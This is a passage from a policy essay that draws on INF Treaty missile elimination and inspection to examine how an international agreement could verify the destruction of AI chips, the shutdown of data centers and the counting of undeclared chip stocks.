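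The shorter-range missiles left service much sooner. The two countries had 90 days to move their deployed missiles, and all the launchers for these missiles, to elimination sites. The missiles and launchers had to go to sites at least 1,000 kilometers apart. The Soviet Union sent the missiles to Saryozek, in Kazakhstan, and the launchers to Stan'kovo, in Byelorussia. That distance would have made it hard for the Soviet Union to use the missiles while they were waiting to be destroyed.

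### What the two sides kept

Both countries kept the nuclear warheads. The protocol let them remove the "nuclear warhead device", the part that explodes, and the guidance elements, which steer the missile, before inspectors saw the missile. They could then reuse the warheads in weapons that the treaty didn't cover.

The United States had insisted on this. Time's *Missiles INF Faces a Final Hurdle* reports that in early 1988 officials, including Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and chief INF negotiator Maynard Glitman, told the Senate they wanted to guard against a shortage of nuclear material and keep Soviet inspectors from seeing sensitive technology. The shortage was a real concern because the government planned to build more weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit: Warheads to Survive Treaty's Ratification* reports that the United States had produced no new uranium for its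 weapons since 1964 and had cut back sharply on plutonium since the 1970s. It maintained its arsenal partly by recycling old warheads.

The officials' explanation was about warheads, but secrecy probably mattered for the guidance equipment too. The inspectors could identify a missile from its size and shape without seeing either part.

Critics objected for different reasons to the treaty's omission of warheads. Senator Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican, complained that the treaty spared "the part of the nuclear weapon that kills people and destroys property". Time treated his complaint as a delaying tactic by a senator who already opposed the treaty. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton professor who was working with Soviet scientists on ways to verify the destruction of warheads, told the Los Angeles Times that it was "a definite omission". Robert Alvarez of the Environmental Policy Institute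 was looking ahead to the next treaty, which might halve the two countries' long-range weapons. He warned that if the warheads from missiles eliminated under both treaties survived, the Pentagon would have plenty of plutonium for new weapons that neither treaty covered.

As critics said, the treaty didn't reduce the amount of nuclear explosive in the world. But a warhead needs something to carry it, and an old Pershing warhead on a slower weapon didn't pose the threat that had alarmed Soviet leaders.

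Destroying the warheads under inspection would also have been much harder. Von Hippel's group was making slow progress on this because both governments kept their weapon designs secret. The American scientists conceded that destroying old warheads would achieve little if both countries could make new material for replacements, and von Hippel wanted to stop production as well. The INF Treaty did ban production of the missiles it eliminated.

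### What the inspectors questioned

Harahan's history records few disagreements at the elimination sites, and the two it describes in detail were minor. Both took place at Davis-Monthan, where Lieutenant Colonel Stephen Boyd was escorting Soviet inspectors. On one visit, the inspectors noticed that some dummy cruise missiles used for training looked different from the others. Boyd and the Air Force staff spent about an hour explaining that one of them contained a fuel bladder so that crews could practice fueling.

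Another time, some of the missile canisters were 20 inches shorter than those in the treaty's official photographs. Boyd inferred that the inspectors were worried about undeclared models of the missile. He said they asked logical questions and didn't accuse anyone of cheating. In their report, the inspectors noted that the training missiles differed but didn't list this as an unresolved problem.

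The most serious inspection dispute in Harahan's history took place at the gate of the Votkinsk factory in March 1990, over the x-raying of missiles. Harahan was the agency's own historian, and he took the Davis-Monthan stories from an interview with Boyd, so Soviet inspectors may have remembered them differently.

If a crew departed from the agreed method, the inspectors could remind their escorts of the rules, but the protocol gave them no right to stop the work. They could also withhold their signatures, and Lajoie said his teams signed only when they were completely satisfied. The governments could take anything the inspectors couldn't settle to the Special Verification Commission, a joint body that handled disputes about compliance.

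### Why the procedure was convincing

The missiles' size made them much easier to identify. Lajoie called them large systems with "a very obvious physical signature", and his inspectors could recognize them with measuring equipment and a scale. Even the slim American cruise missile came in a canister almost seven meters long. A crew could hardly have swapped a missile for something else unnoticed during the inspection.

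The inspectors also worked through a fixed list. If nine missiles left Postavy, the next six-monthly update had to show nine fewer at the base, and the national total had to fall by nine once they were destroyed. Because production was banned, the totals could not legitimately rise. But the list could still be wrong, and inspectors couldn't tell from watching missiles explode at Kapustin Yar whether others were hidden elsewhere.

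Before work began, the negotiators had settled most arguments about what counted as destruction by agreeing on methods for each type of equipment, down to the length of chassis that workers had to remove. Each country also inspected the other's sites and escorted the other's inspectors at its own, as Lajoie's agency did for the United States. Anyone who made an inspection difficult therefore had reason to expect the same treatment in return.

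The inspectors recorded each missile's type, but nobody had to prove that it worked, so a faulty SS-20 counted the same as a good one. This hardly mattered under a total ban, because the good missiles had to be destroyed too. It would have been a serious weakness in a treaty that cut each side's missiles by half, because a country could have destroyed its worst missiles and kept the best.

Lajoie's inspectors could visit only the places on the declared list. He told his audience that satellites and other national technical means, which could cover the whole Soviet Union, were "by far the more crucial capability".

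## What would count as destroying an AI chip or closing a data center?

An agreement to destroy AI hardware would need to specify which chips it covers. It would also need to specify which parts the owner must destroy, because a workshop can reuse working parts from a damaged server.

### From the chip to the power line

The processor die, a thin piece of silicon about the size of a large postage stamp, sits at the center of an AI chip and does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it hold the model's weights and other data. Grunewald and Akula (2026) explain in *High-Bandwidth Memory* that AI processors calculate so fast that they often have to wait for data. Manufacturers therefore stack several memory dies, run tiny vertical connections through them and mount the stack next to the processor on a shared piece of silicon. The memory now accounts for half the cost of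 making an AI chip.

The processor and memory together form a package, which is what most people mean by a chip. The manufacturer solders the package to a circuit board that supplies its power. A typical server holds eight of these boards, along with ordinary processors, storage drives and fans. Cables and switches connect the servers, and the building provides electricity and cooling.

Damage is generally easier to repair the further it is from the die. An electrician can restore the power, and a technician can replace a cable or a fan. Businesses already repair broken circuit boards.

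### What workshops can repair

The United States has banned sales of Nvidia's H100 to China since 2022, so Nvidia can't legally repair the ones that smugglers bring in. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reports that about a dozen small companies repair them instead. One repairs up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month. Another repairs up to 200 a month and charges about a tenth of each chip's original price. The companies fix fans, circuit boards and memory faults and replace broken parts, but their listed services don't include mending a processor die.

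Other factories move working processors to new boards. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes a video of a Chinese production line where robots do much of the work of taking processors and memory off gaming cards and putting them on boards designed for servers. Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards* reports that one factory converted about 1,000 cards in November and about 4,000 in December. If a country smashed only the boards that hold its AI chips, a factory like this could probably reuse many of the processors.

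People have also salvaged the memory. Grunewald and Akula write that several Taiwanese companies reportedly got around American export controls by loosely attaching Samsung memory to very simple processors so that Chinese buyers could remove it. An analyst's account in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* suggests that they used weak solder that melts at a low temperature. Ordinary AI chips would be harder to take apart because they aren't designed for it. But China would have good reason to try, because it is short of this memory. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million Samsung stacks before the controls took effect.

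The INF protocol's rule against cutting missile parts at their assembly joints suggests that destroying an AI chip would mean breaking its processor and memory dies, not just separating them at joints such as the solder. The circuits in the dies are far too small for a workshop to reconnect. A scratch or a chipped corner might not be enough, because a lightly damaged die might still partly work. Chipmakers already sell large processors with some faulty sections switched off.

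### What the standards for destroying electronics require

Governments already have rules for destroying electronics that hold secrets. The American National Security Agency's *Policy Manual 9-12* (2014) allows its staff to burn solid-state devices or grind them into particles about 2 millimeters across. These devices include memory chips and some programmable processors. Grinding the H100's 814-square-millimeter processor die this finely would leave about 200 pieces.

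These rules are meant to protect data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the American government, defines sanitization in its *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* as making data infeasible to access "for a given level of effort". An owner can sometimes do that by deleting the key to encrypted data, which leaves the hardware working. When an owner destroys the device instead, the test is whether a laboratory could still recover the data, according to BitRaser, which sells erasure software.

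An agreement on AI chips would need a different test, based on whether anyone could make the chip compute again. A fragment of memory might hold readable data but be useless for computing. Two-millimeter particles may therefore be smaller than necessary, and breaking each die into a few pieces might be enough. Before an agreement took effect, engineers from each side could settle this by trying to revive chips the other side had broken.

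Secrecy rules can also make it harder to count destroyed devices. NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) tells staff to remove labels showing what a device was used for, destroy devices in bulk where feasible and mix the debris. That protects secrets, but an inspector couldn't tell how many devices were in the mixture. Under a treaty, inspectors would have to record the serial numbers and weigh each batch before workers mixed anything.

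### Which chips an agreement would cover

Scher and colleagues write that "there isn't a bright line" between AI chips and other advanced chips. Their draft defines AI chips as those designed mainly for AI, adds that other hardware may count if people can effectively repurpose it, and leaves the exact wording to an annex. In practice, the draft relies on computing capacity. Its rules for declared sites apply to any set of chips totaling more than 16 H100-equivalents, each defined as 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Chips count as a set if they are in the same place, the links between their servers together carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or they work on the same job.

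Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would therefore be covered, but two would not, because they contain exactly 16 chips. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because that many H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which their monitoring of training begins, and two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. They say the threshold might have to be lowered to eight.

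The INF Treaty named the existing missile types and banned any others in the same range. Naming them avoided some arguments, such as over the SS-23's true range.

A list of chips would go out of date much faster than a list of missiles. Companies also design chips to fit the rules. BNN Bloomberg describes Nvidia's H20 as a chip developed for China to comply with American restrictions, and Tom's Hardware reports that the RTX 4090D, a gaming card for the Chinese market, was expected to be about 5 percent slower than the original RTX 4090. A limit on total computing capacity would cover such chips, since a slower chip still adds to the total, and would also cover a room full of converted gaming cards.

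The capacity rule also has a weakness, because it counts arithmetic speed and ignores memory. The H20 has extra memory bandwidth, which suits it to inference, so its score would understate its usefulness. Scher and colleagues argue that memory matters less than speed overall. That is reasonable for a rule mainly about training, but less so now that trained models can do AI research.

The rule also misses chips that an owner spreads out. A hundred unconnected rooms with 16 H100s each would hold 1,600 chips, and no single room would exceed the limit. The draft forbids splitting up clusters to evade the rules, but inspectors would have to show that intent. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run over a network.

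Finding a single chip would therefore be much less informative than finding a single missile would have been under the INF Treaty's total ban. An H100 in an office would not be evidence of a violation, because the draft lets people keep small numbers of them. A destruction agreement could reduce this problem by combining two rules, as the INF Treaty did. It could list the most powerful chips by name and require owners to destroy every one, then apply a capacity limit to everything else.

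### A procedure for one data hall

None of the proposals describes how inspectors would watch a data center's chips being destroyed. The procedure below is an illustration, adapted from the missile rules and the standards above. It assumes a hall with 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers.

1. Thirty days ahead, the owner's government sends the other side a register with the serial number and position of every chip. The draft by Scher and colleagues already requires a register of this kind for covered clusters. Inspectors arrive, count the chips, compare the labels with the register and install cameras.
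2. The owner takes out the storage drives and erases or destroys them. The inspectors don't need to read the drives, only to check that no AI chips leave with them. The chips' own high-bandwidth memory loses its contents when the power goes off.
3. Inspectors disconnect the servers from the network and run a test program that they have brought with them. They check that each chip has the right speed, memory and power consumption.
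4. Workers remove the chips and take off the metal parts that cool them, so that the inspectors can see the packages. The inspectors scan the serial numbers again and keep the chips in sight from then on.
5. Workers weigh a batch, put it through a grinder and weigh the residue.
6. Both sides sign a certificate listing the serial numbers, and the owner's government deletes those chips from the register.

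The test in step 3 matters because labels are easy to fake. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that the men set out thousands of non-working dummy servers to fool the manufacturer's auditors after the real ones had gone to China. Before a later government inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and put them on dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. The charges are still unproven. A government that wanted to keep its chips could presumably make better fakes than smugglers.

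Inspectors would do better to test all 1,250 servers, because testing a small sample would leave too much room for cheating. If one server in 20 were a fake, 60 random tests would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But one server in 20 would account for about 500 chips in this hall, roughly 30 times the draft's threshold. Even 300 tests without a failure could leave a dozen fakes in place of almost 100 real chips. Many servers can run the test at the same time, but inspectors would have to disconnect each one first, because a fake could otherwise pass the questions to a real machine somewhere else.

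The test also shows whether the chips work, which matters under a plan like Greenblatt's because an owner could offer its worst ones. It would have many to choose from, since Nvidia's chips generally run for two to five years before needing repair, according to industry sources who spoke to BNN Bloomberg. Worn chips may also be hard to recognize by sight. Some data centers have refurbished used cards and sold them as new, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*.

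Weighing is much less useful for chips than it was for missiles. An H100's processor die weighs about 1.5 grams, by a rough calculation from its area and the usual thickness of a silicon wafer. All 10,000 dies in the hall would weigh about 15 kilograms, a small part of a pile that also includes circuit boards and other metal. If someone replaced the dies with blank silicon before the grinding, weighing wouldn't detect it. Weighing can confirm that workers didn't carry off part of a batch, but the inspectors would depend mainly on the test and on keeping the chips in sight afterward.

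### How long a million chips would take

The INF countries destroyed 2,692 missiles in about 35 months, or about 77 a month. Destroying one million chips in three years would mean about 910 a day, or one every 95 seconds around the clock. At that rate, the 10,000-chip hall would take 11 days.

That looks manageable for machines. The Chinese factory that converted 4,000 gaming cards in a month handled about 130 a day, even though its workers had to keep the processors intact. Seven factories at that rate could process 910 a day. Inspectors would have far less time for each item than they had at Kapustin Yar. They would therefore depend on scanners and automated tests, and would have to trust that nobody had tampered with them.

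A million chips is also a small part of the total. Epoch AI estimates that 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, and the industry has sold many more since. Destroying those 20 million over three years would mean destroying about 18,000 a day. The number of physical chips would be lower, because most newer chips count as more than one H100-equivalent, so destroying the newest chips first would remove more computing power per day.

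The countries could also begin with the biggest sites. The online companion to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies suggests a similar order for gathering chips. States would declare data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days. This would let a limited number of inspectors deal with a large share of the capacity early, but the companion acknowledges that it would also give states more time to hide chips elsewhere.

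### Switching off, sealing and unplugging

If states shut the data centers first and destroyed the chips later, an owner might be able to restart them in the meantime.

If the owner of the 10,000-chip hall turned the power back on and ran the chips at half their rated 8-bit speed, they would perform about 10^19 operations a second. The chips would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about 28 hours, and in under five days they could repeat the computing that went into DeepSeek-R1. Monthly visits would be far too infrequent to catch this in time. A meter on the power line would be better, because 10,000 H100s draw about 7 megawatts at full power, even before cooling. Removing the hall's transformers would slow a restart, since the owner would have to obtain and install new ones.

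Seals don't slow the owner down much, and they reveal tampering only once an inspector looks or an alarm goes off. Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger version in which a secure processor controls the chip from inside an enclosure that destroys it if anyone tampers. They estimate that engineers could design and test one such device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Until then, seals are useful mainly if the other government is ready to react within a day or so.

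Removing only the fast connections between groups of chips would let the owner keep running some AI models. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text requests and answers, but not the constant exchange of results that a large training run needs. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology.

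The limit would still need to be set carefully, because 128 H100s running at the same half speed could reach 10^24 operations by themselves in about 90 days. The owner could also put the fast cables and switches back, so inspectors would have to watch the connections and remove or destroy the spare equipment. Even then, the owner would only need new networking equipment to restart.

### What would be left afterward

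The buildings would survive unless the agreement required their demolition. An empty data hall with working cooling and a large grid connection could take new AI chips as soon as the owner obtained them. States could demolish the halls, as the Soviet Union demolished its SS-20 garages, but a hall can also house ordinary computers for banks or hospitals. Removing part of the power supply would be a compromise, since those computers could run on the rest. If chip factories stayed open, the wait for new chips could be fairly short, so an intact building would matter more.

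The people and their knowledge would survive too. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do frontier AI research. They also cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about seven. Everyone in the field knows how it works, and inspectors couldn't remove that knowledge. The INF Treaty also left missile engineers with their knowledge, but new ideas didn't make its missiles several times easier to build.

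Model weights are the closest match to the nuclear warheads that the INF countries kept. A warhead needs a missile or some other weapon to carry it, and a model needs chips to run on. In both cases, a government could destroy the expensive hardware, keep the warheads or weights, and move them to hardware that an agreement doesn't cover.

For the largest models, that hardware could be quite small. A model with a trillion weights takes up about one terabyte if each weight occupies one byte. The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, sixteen H100s, has almost 1.3 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, enough to hold such a model and run it for a limited number of users. A big data center can run many thousands of copies, so destroying it would still reduce the threat, as destroying the missiles did.

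The comparison with warheads fails for model weights because anyone who has the weights can easily copy them onto another drive, while a warhead contains scarce nuclear material and a government has to guard each one. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of them, and according to the draft, stopping people from using those models isn't feasible. Even for a secret model, an inspector who watched one copy being erased couldn't know how many others there were.

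Model weights can also help a country recover, whereas a warhead in storage is no help in designing a missile. A model running on a few leftover chips can write code and assist with research, including research on training new models with less computing. Destroying the large data centers would make this work much slower, but to stop it, an agreement would also need rules for the small clusters that remained.

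## How would each side know that the declared stock is the whole stock?

Destroying everything on a list achieves little if the list leaves out a large part of the stock. Under the INF Treaty, each country wrote its own list, and the other had to decide whether to believe that list.

### The missile lists and the inspections

A memorandum attached to the treaty listed each country's missiles and their locations as of 1 November 1987. Richter gives the totals as 1,836 Soviet missiles and 859 American ones. By the time inspections began in July 1988, an update had changed them to 1,846 and 846. The Soviet total rose by only ten, but the new list had 31 more shorter-range missiles and 21 fewer of the other types.

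The baseline inspections checked these lists. In 60 days, 20 American teams of ten people carried out 129 inspections in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. They went to 79 missile bases, 19 storage depots and 12 repair shops, among other places. The Soviet Union, which had far fewer sites to check, carried out 31.

Once a team named the site it wanted to see, the other side had one hour to stop missiles and related equipment from leaving. The inspectors had to reach the site within nine hours. They could post people at the exits, and their escorts gave them a diagram showing the number and location of the missiles and launchers there. They could then look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a listed item. Richter writes that the results generally confirmed the declared figures and that each side came to trust the other's intentions more.

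The short-notice inspections began at the end of August 1988. A team gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival in the country but named the site only after landing. Each side could make 20 such visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185. A team could choose only from the listed sites, including those that had closed, so it could not check an unlisted warehouse for missiles, even though Richter describes the inspections as "anytime, anywhere".

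The United States had accepted this limit deliberately. In a speech a week after the treaty was signed, Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, said it couldn't guarantee that the Soviet Union had no hidden missiles (the text is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, 1988). He said that only a right to inspect any place at any time, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of such a guarantee, and that Washington didn't want Soviet inspectors to have the same right in the United States.

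The Soviet Union might also have hidden banned missiles among permitted ones. It converted some SS-20 bases to house the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed and that looked much like the SS-20 from outside. According to Richter, inspectors used radiation detectors to tell the two missiles apart, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. The United States could also ask the Soviet Union, six times a year for up to three years, to open the roofs of all the launcher garages at a base for long-range mobile missiles so that satellites could see inside. An agreement that left some data centers running would face a similar problem, since the easiest place to hide extra AI chips might be a building allowed to have them.

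### How many SS-20s were there?

The SS-20 was the missile that mattered most, and American intelligence agencies disagreed widely about how many the Soviet Union had. The Soviet Union declared 650, later corrected to 654. According to a February 1988 New York City Tribune article that is also in the CIA file, the CIA and the State Department had each estimated 550 to 600 the year before, then raised their estimates to 700 after seeing the Soviet figure. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) estimated 1,000 to 1,200, and the figure in a draft of the agencies' joint estimate was 950. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, so these numbers are less certain than published estimates would be.

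Much of the difference seems to have come from spare missiles. The Pentagon assumed that every launcher had at least one reload missile, which led to an estimate of 800 to 900 missiles in the field and another 200 to 300 in storage. Some DIA estimates were higher because there were signs that the Soviet Union had five missiles for each launcher.

The Soviet Union had left out about 7 percent of its SS-20s if the CIA's estimate of 700 was right, and between 35 and 46 percent if the DIA's was. Senator Helms, the treaty's leading opponent, accused Moscow of concealing between 165 and 300 of them. The Tribune's sources said Defense Secretary Carlucci asked the DIA's director to lower the agency's estimate, since a high one could endanger ratification. The director reportedly refused because he had no new intelligence to justify a change.

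The baseline inspections couldn't settle this argument, because any hidden SS-20s would have been kept away from the inspected sites. The administration argued instead that a secret stock would soon be of little use. Nitze said the Soviet Union couldn't test the missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing. Carlucci told the Senate much the same. Caspar Weinberger, Carlucci's predecessor, said he didn't know whether the Soviet Union had 200 extra missiles, but he supported the treaty anyway.

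### The SS-23s that belonged to other countries

The treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union each to eliminate "its" missiles, which left out missiles of the same types held by Soviet allies. East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23s of their own, but this became known only after the treaty was in force. INF inspectors had no right to count these missiles or watch their destruction. Richter writes that the smaller countries on both sides chose to get rid of their shorter-range missiles, and did so between 1991 and 2002 without INF inspections.

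West Germany's Pershing missiles were also outside the treaty, but everyone knew about them, whereas the SS-23s owned by Soviet allies came as a surprise. If the DIA was right about the SS-20s, the Soviet declaration was false. The SS-23s did not necessarily make it false, because an accurate list of the Soviet Union's own missiles could omit those its allies owned. American negotiators might still reasonably have felt misled.

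AI chips offer many more opportunities of this sort. An American company can own a data center in the Persian Gulf, and a Chinese company can rent time on chips in Malaysia. An agreement that covered only chips on each country's soil would miss both, and one that covered only the chips each country owned would still miss the rented ones. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) discusses a two-country deal to monitor AI training and notes that a real one would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services.

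### What outsiders know about the stock of chips

The world total is easier to estimate than any one country's share, because a few companies design most AI chips and there are records of their sales. By the end of 2025, 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold. If Epoch AI's national shares of the computing power added since 2022 apply to that whole total, the United States had about 14 million, China 2 million and the rest of the world 3.6 million. Countries outside the two main parties would then hold almost twice as much as China.

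Smuggling makes the national figures less reliable. When smugglers take a server to China, the manufacturer's records may still place it in the country where the buyer claimed it would stay. Nobody has a firm count of the smuggled chips, but the amount of repair work in China suggests that many thousands are in use. The Chinese government may not have a complete list either, so it could leave some out of its declaration by mistake. The United States would have trouble telling such a mistake from a lie.

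Outsiders have much less evidence about the chips that China makes itself. One reader answered Greenblatt's 5 percent margin by pointing out that estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip production from Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, differ by 50 percent. The reader doubted that either government would do better than independent researchers in the next few years. Governments could open up their manufacturers' records, but the reader thought each might reasonably suspect that the other's records were false.

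Greenblatt thinks countries probably won't start hiding chips until fairly late, so ordinary business records from before then will still exist. This is an advantage over the missile case, because SS-20s weren't sold commercially and so left no sales records or shareholder reports. But the SS-20 estimates give little reason to trust a margin of 5 percent. The CIA and State Department estimates were 8 to 15 percent below the number Moscow later declared, and the DIA's was at least 50 percent above it.

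A margin of 5 percent could also let a country hide almost 10 percent of its chips. Suppose that a country has 100 chips and its rival estimates 95, which is 5 percent too low. The rival knows that its estimate could instead be 5 percent too high, so it has to accept any declaration above about 90. The country could then hide almost 10 chips without contradicting the estimate. This would be risky, because the country wouldn't know whether the estimate was too high or too low.

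### How inspectors would look for missing chips

Scher and colleagues would look for undeclared chips through sales records, electricity use, interviews and challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites that a country hasn't declared.

Sales records allow a simple check. If a company bought 50,000 chips and declares 47,000, it has to explain what happened to the other 3,000. But there are many possible innocent explanations. The company may have thrown away broken chips or sold old ones to a dealer who kept poor records. The draft's rules on broken chips would help, but only from the day they took effect. By then, companies will have been discarding chips for years, and a government could claim that the ones it had hidden were among them.

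Electricity use is a good way to find big data centers, but it works less well for small ones. By the same rough arithmetic as for the 10,000-chip hall, 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide from a power company or a satellite that measures heat. A thousand H100s draw about 0.7 megawatts, roughly as much as 600 American homes. A factory or an ordinary data center could easily use that much without any AI chips.

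A site with a thousand chips could still break the draft's rules. At the per-chip speed assumed for the 10,000-chip hall, it would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in less than 12 days. A data center can therefore be small enough to be hard to find from its electricity use, yet large enough to break the agreement. Someone hiding 100,000 chips would have good reason to split them among a hundred such sites, although that would make it harder to use them all for one training run.

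Interviews might reveal sites that the records and power meters miss. A secret site needs people to install the servers, replace parts and run the models, and hiding more sites takes more people. Inspectors could ask the staff of chip companies and AI laboratories where equipment went and which colleagues had suddenly changed jobs. This works only if people dare to answer, and a government willing to hide a data center might also threaten its staff.

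Challenge inspections would let inspectors follow up a tip. The INF Treaty gave them no such right, but both sides expected to need one in START, the next treaty. In his 1987 speech, Nitze said that the Soviet Union had accepted in principle inspections of suspected sites for START. He thought they were necessary because START would set numerical limits instead of a ban. Greenblatt's plan would need them for the same reason.

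### Why deeper cuts need better counts

Suppose the parties agree to destroy 90 percent of their chips, and one party has 100 chips but declares only 95. It destroys 90 percent of those, or 85.5, and keeps 9.5. With the five hidden chips, it has 14.5 left instead of the 10 it was supposed to keep. The reader who answered Greenblatt gave the result as 15 percent, which is slightly too high because it counts a tenth of the hidden chips twice.

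In general, if *u* is the undeclared share of the stock and *d* is the share of the declared chips that the party destroys, the share remaining is

(1 − *d*)(1 − *u*) + *u*

The first part is what remains of the declared chips, and the second is the hidden chips. An honest party would have 1 − *d* left, so the cheat's surplus is *u* × *d*. This never exceeds the hidden share, but it becomes very large relative to what the other side has left as *d* approaches 1.

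| Agreed cut | Honest party keeps | Keeps if 1% is hidden | Keeps if 5% is hidden | Keeps if 20% is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90.1% | 90.5% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% | 28% |
| 99% | 1% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| 100% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 20% |

If a party hides 5 percent of its chips and agrees to destroy half its stock, it ends up with 5 percent more than it should have. After a 90 percent cut it has 45 percent more, and after a 99 percent cut it has almost six times as much as it should. To keep the surplus below a tenth of what an honest party would have left, inspectors could miss up to 10 percent of the original stock for a 50 percent cut, about 1 percent for a 90 percent cut, and about 0.1 percent for a 99 percent cut.

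The formula assumes that both sides start with equal stocks, but the United States and China don't. If both cut their chips by 90 percent from the rough totals above, China would have about 200,000 H100-equivalents left. If the United States hid just 5 percent of its original stock, that would be about 720,000, more than three times what China was allowed to keep. China would therefore need a much more accurate count of American chips than the United States would need of Chinese ones. Most of the commercial records are also in the United States, so the Chinese government would have to rely heavily on documents from American companies, which Greenblatt's critic expected it to refuse to do.

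This seems to favor small cuts, but a small cut achieves less. A country that destroyed 10 percent of its chips would hardly slow down, whether or not it had hidden any. The parties could start with a cut that their existing estimates can support, use the inspections to improve the count, and then agree to a deeper cut. The INF countries didn't need these stages, because they were willing to destroy every declared missile even though some American officials thought hundreds were undeclared.

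### How much doubt is tolerable?

The INF Treaty's supporters had to persuade the Senate that some uncertainty was acceptable. Nitze's standard was that the United States should be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sets a similar standard for AI: inspectors should be very likely to notice cheating, and to notice it before a country gains a meaningful advantage. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, cautions that states might agree on rules for AI and still be unable to make a deal because they couldn't check that others were following them.

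Engineering can't settle how much checking is enough, as Daley illustrates with the nuclear test ban negotiations. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the United States wanted seven. Both governments knew that seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each number was a political judgment, rather than a scientific calculation, about how much doubt to accept and how much spying to risk. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only ones that would have required inspections.

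Opponents of a test ban also argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavern. Daley says this was a real possibility, but how well it would work depended on the rock, the construction and whether anything else gave the test away. Opponents assumed conditions that suited the cheater, then argued that any remaining chance of evasion made a ban unacceptable. Opponents of an agreement on chips could do the same, since there will always be another mine or military bunker that might contain a data center, and they can ask how inspectors would find it.

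Daley, writing about an agreement to declare large training runs, worries mainly that attempts to reduce doubt can make an agreement harder to reach. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. The other government then becomes less certain and asks for more access, which makes the first one more worried about spying. Better AI makes this worse, because it can extract more secrets from the same data. Destroying chips reveals less about how their owner used them than declaring training runs does. But much of the same secrecy problem would arise when inspectors needed access to search for undeclared chips, because the obvious places to look include military bases and intelligence agencies.

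Daley recommends that the two sides test their methods together before negotiations get serious. An international group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, although it took them two decades. For chips, a useful test might be for one side to hide a known number in a region full of ordinary data centers and let the other try to count the hidden chips. Negotiators could then put a measured error rate into the formula instead of guessing at 5 percent.

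In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) warn AI researchers against planning for the worst case. Both come from the nuclear field, where they say politics has been a bigger obstacle to verification than technology. They understand why governments think about the worst case when a technology could do enormous damage, and they think fear of an adversary reaching a crucial threshold first has become one of the main worries about AI. But a government that insists on ruling out every hidden chip will never sign an agreement. It would then have no inspectors, and would know less about its rival's chips than it would under an imperfect agreement.

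This advice is easier to follow for missiles than for chips, because a hidden missile loses value over time, while a hidden data center might become more valuable. Missile crews need training, and a missile that nobody tests becomes less reliable. The owner of a secret data center can test and use it every day, and only heat would leave the building. The chips do wear out, and repairing them would take spare parts that the agreement might have made scarce. But if the number of operations needed to train a given model keeps falling threefold each year, then in less than three years 5 percent of today's chips could do what all of them can do now. Progress would probably be slower if most researchers had lost their computers, so this is closer to an upper limit on what the hidden chips could do than a forecast.

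A few secret SS-20s also wouldn't have changed the balance of power much. Nitze pointed out that NATO would still have about 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe after the treaty, some of which could reach deep into the Soviet Union. But if the United States and China destroyed all their AI chips, a hidden data center might be the only large one in the world.

The parties could reduce that danger by each keeping an inspected reserve as large as the amount they think the other might be hiding. If each suspected the other of hiding 5 percent of its stock, the United States would need a reserve of only about 100,000 H100-equivalents, but China would need about 720,000, more than a third of its chips. A deal that let China keep that many would be hard to describe as an agreement to destroy AI chips, so China would have a strong interest in getting the American count right.

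## How were missile factories watched, and could chip factories be watched the same way?

Even a complete count of chips would achieve little if factories could replace the ones inspectors had seen destroyed. The INF Treaty banned production of the missiles it eliminated and of their stages and launchers. To check the ban, each country posted inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants.

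### Why Votkinsk and Magna

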